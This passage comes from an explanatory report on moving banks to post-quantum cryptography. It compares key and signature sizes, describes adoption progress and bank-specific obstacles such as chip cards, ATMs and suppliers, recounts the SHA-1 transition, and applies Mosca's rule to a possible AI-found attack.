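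If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, X25519 may now be the weaker half of the hybrid, with ML-KEM protecting the connection if X25519 is broken. That makes it urgent to add ML-KEM to connections that use only a curve. The possible weakness is a poor reason to remove the curve, since a partial weakness would still leave an attacker with a lot of computation to do, and nobody outside a small group knows how much.

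### Alternatives to structured lattices

Banks that want a backup method based on different mathematics have several options, but all of them need more data. The table lists the smallest standard or proposed version of each, with today's elliptic-curve methods for comparison.

| Method | Use | What it relies on | Public key | Signature or encrypted secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Signatures | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
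| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| X25519 | Key agreement | Elliptic curves | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-KEM | Key agreement | Structured lattices | 800 bytes | 768 bytes |
| HQC | Key agreement | Error-correcting codes | About 2,200 bytes | About 4,400 bytes |
| FrodoKEM | Key agreement | Unstructured lattices | 9,616 bytes | About 9,700 bytes |
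| McEliece | Key agreement | Error-correcting codes | 261,120 bytes | 96 bytes |

Hash-based signatures have the simplest foundation. In the earliest kind, from the 1970s, the signer creates two random secrets for each bit of a 256-bit message, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit. To change a bit, a forger would have to find the hidden secret from its hash. Each key can safely sign only one message, so SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, joins a vast number of such keys in trees of hashes. Signing with its most compact version takes on the order of a thousand times as long as signing with ML-DSA. That is fast enough for a company that signs a few software updates a month but would slow down a payment system that signs thousands of messages a second.

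Code-based methods deliberately add errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key can correct them efficiently. McEliece was the cautious choice until the attack published in August. Its public key is also impractically large for a phone that needs a new one for every connection. The key's size would matter less between two data centres that keep the same key for a year, because each later message is only 96 bytes. HQC is easier to use on the web, and its security, unlike McEliece's, doesn't depend on disguising a special code.

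FrodoKEM does not use the structure that Anthropic's attack exploits. It is tens of times slower than ML-KEM but still takes only about a millisecond on a server, so the extra data is usually the bigger drawback. Other attacks are still possible. The cr.yp.to blog describes one on FrodoKEM's original version, in which someone who collected 2^40 messages (about a trillion) sent to the same key could decrypt one of them with a large but feasible computation. FrodoKEM's designers then revised the scheme.

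### How far the change has got

The replacement of key agreement is much further along than that of signatures. In April 2026 Cloudflare measured post-quantum encryption on more than 65% of the human traffic reaching its network, and a more recent figure is about 70%. Ryan says that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. The change was quick because a few companies control most browsers and a large share of web servers, and both update automatically.

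Those figures count connections between people and Cloudflare. They leave out what banks send to one another or between their own computers, so they don't measure how much of a bank's traffic is protected.

Signatures lag behind. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a study in which the American research organisation MITRE also found this. Ryan reports that some organisations have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA, but that few protocols use it yet. One reason is that signatures were less urgent while the only threat was a future quantum computer. Another reason is that ML-DSA signatures and keys are much larger. A typical secure web connection involves about five signatures and two public keys, which take up 448 bytes with P-256 and nearly 15,000 with ML-DSA.

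Browser makers therefore plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority hashes a million certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It signs only that hash instead of each certificate, and the browser can fetch the signed hash in advance. A website then has to send only the 20 hashes that connect its certificate to the signed hash, or 640 bytes. Google expects certificate authorities to offer the new certificates very early in 2027.

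Comparable figures for banks are scarce, and the best available evidence is how few suitable products they can buy. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 records of cryptographic products that had passed the US government's tests. Only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and six of those were for hardware security modules. A bank's security rules often require modules that have passed these or similar tests, so it may have to wait even if it has the money and staff to change.

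### What is slow in a bank

The first job is to find every use of the old methods. A network scan shows which algorithms the network's connections use, but not which algorithm was used to sign an old contract or which library a supplier built into a program. Even the public web is hard to survey. Certificate authorities disclose their certificates in a shared database, but the database doesn't list key types, so Hurst had to download and examine the certificates. Most banks have no such database for their private certificates. AI models could speed up the search by reading source code, where the bank has it.

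Next, the bank has to wait for its suppliers. The OpenSSL library added ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025, but the version for regulated users did not get its government certificate until November 2026. Hurst notes that vendors must still build that version into their products. If a vendor has copied the library into its own program, updating OpenSSL on the bank's servers does not update the vendor's copy.

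Larger signatures cause problems even where the software is ready. A payment system may have reserved 256 bytes for a signature because 2,048-bit RSA signatures are that long. An ML-DSA signature is more than nine times as long, so engineers may need to change message formats, databases and every program that reads them.

Chip cards have a tighter limit on how much data they can send. To check a card without a live connection, a terminal must read roughly three signatures and two public keys, which total 9,884 bytes with ML-DSA. A contactless card sends about 106,000 bits a second, so the transfer alone would take three-quarters of a second, but a busy transit gate aims to finish in about half a second. Shops can avoid the problem by checking every payment with the bank, but some transit gates can't. Once a new card design exists, the bank must also wait several years for old cards to expire.

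A cash machine stores its encryption keys in a tamper-resistant keypad. If the keypad can't run the new algorithms, a technician has to replace it. The machine's maker, the bank and any company that processes the machine's transactions must also agree on the new way to send master keys.

Partners that are slow to upgrade can delay everyone else. A bank gains some secrecy each time another connection switches to a hybrid, but it gains little from new signatures until it stops accepting the old kind, because a forger can use whichever method is weakest. If a central bank let 999 banks sign payments with ML-DSA but kept accepting RSA from the last one, an attacker who could break RSA could still forge that bank's payments. If the system accepted both methods from everybody, the attacker could forge payments from every bank.

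### How long it took to replace SHA-1

Cryptanalysts published the first attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005. Replacing it should have been easy, because its successor, SHA-2, had been a US standard since 2002 and left certificates almost the same size. But Google waited until September 2014 to announce that Chrome would phase out SHA-1 certificates. Certificate authorities had agreed to stop issuing them after the end of 2015, and Chrome completed its phase-out in January 2017.

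The payments industry missed that date. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay asked for new SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its terminals could not accept SHA-2 ones. Mozilla agreed to an exception, since refusing would have stopped shops from taking cards. NIST does not plan to end the last permitted uses of SHA-1 until 2030, 25 years after the attack.

Chrome gave websites 28 months to replace their SHA-1 certificates, and has given them 102 days to replace certificates from authorities that use P-256. Websites can probably meet the shorter deadline because certificates now expire sooner and renew automatically. Payment terminals have changed much less since 2016.

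### Being ready to change again

The P-256 deadline tests crypto-agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly, without rebuilding the system. A certificate authority that already runs a second set of keys on a larger elliptic curve can start issuing certificates with those. Hurst counted the intermediate keys, which do the everyday signing, at each affected company.

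| Company | Intermediate keys on P-256 | Intermediate keys on larger curves |
|---|---|---|
| Sectigo | 248 | 30 |
| Amazon | 27 | 35 |
| DigiCert | 11 | 53 |
| Google | 9 | 0 |
| SSL.com | 4 | 48 |

By this measure DigiCert and SSL.com are well prepared, while Google has no larger-curve intermediate certificate to switch to and must create one or use RSA. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate business, says Google chose P-256 because it made websites faster and because everyone expected a quantum computer to break both sizes of curve together. Few people planned for an attack that might affect one size much sooner than the other.

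Hurst advises building the second route and using it regularly in production, so that it works when needed. For a bank, this could mean sending a small share of real payments with post-quantum signatures long before it has to. Supporting both methods means more code to maintain, and it creates a new danger that an attacker will trick two computers into choosing the weaker of the methods they both support. The bank therefore needs a way to switch an old method off.

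### Mosca's rule when the date is unknown

Mosca's rule checks whether a bank can finish in time by adding the years its data must stay secret to the years migration will take. If those are seven and eight, breaking the encryption within 15 years would expose data that must still be secret.

The rule gives different answers for different parts of the same bank, as these illustrative figures show.

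| System | Years of secrecy needed | Years to replace | A break is too soon within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between old internal systems | 7 | 8 | 15 years |
| The bank's website, with a hybrid | 7 | 1 | 8 years |
| Signatures on payments | 0 | 8 | 8 years |

Until 2026, most planners took the rule's third number, the time until a break, from forecasts about quantum computers. Those forecasts have often been wrong, but engineers can at least track progress by counting qubits and measuring error rates. If people used an AI model to find an attack that runs on ordinary computers, there might be no such signs beforehand, and they might keep the attack secret.

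Suppose a bank estimates a 30% chance that a quantum computer will break its encryption within 15 years, and a 3% chance each year that AI will find a practical attack for ordinary computers. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, but even 3% a year would raise the total chance of a break within 15 years from 30% to about 56%. The bank would also face some of the risk sooner, because the 3% applies next year, when a quantum break is very unlikely.

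The bank can reduce its risk by shortening the migration, though it can't change that 3%. If it finished in three years instead of eight, a break would expose data that still had to be secret only if it came within ten years. With a 10% chance of a quantum break by then and the same 3% a year from AI, the risk would fall from 56% to about 34%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the seven years the data has to stay secret, and the bank could reduce that part only by sending or keeping less data.
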